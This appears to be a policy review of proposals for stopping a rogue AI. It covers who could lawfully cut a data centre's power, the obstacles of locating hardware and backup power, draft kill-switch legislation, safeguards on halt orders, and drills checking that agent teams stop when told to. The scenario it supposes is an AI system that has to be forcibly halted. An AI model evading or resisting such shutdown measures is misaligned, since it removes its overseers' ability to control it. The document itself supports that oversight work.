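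*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off a rogue AI's electricity quickly as a last resort. They would first have to find the right hardware. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. If companies refused to act, the most realistic route would be a court order. The paper criticises current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

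### Who has the authority

When an agent is part of a company's software, either the vendor or the company's own IT chief might have to stop it, and the contract may not specify which. Responsibility is also unclear in government. A June 2026 executive order divides AI security tasks among five officials without naming a lead, and none of the five was involved when Anthropic withdrew its models.

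The AI Kill Switch Act would resolve this for the largest developers by giving the decision to one official. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to decide, and a federal appeals court could review the result. The AI Emergency Button Act would avoid giving the government a new power, but it would leave activation to the developer, which profits from the model.

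Perez suggests safeguards that would make a government power to order halts easier to accept. Each order should name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, limit disruption to other users and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. It should also state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met. These safeguards would impose little burden, and the terms for resuming would fill a gap in all forty texts.

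Customers can impose requirements sooner than Congress can. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that organisations should not give agents access to their systems until a drill shows that agents told to stop can no longer reach anything. The drill should involve agents working as a team, because testing one agent can miss what several do together.
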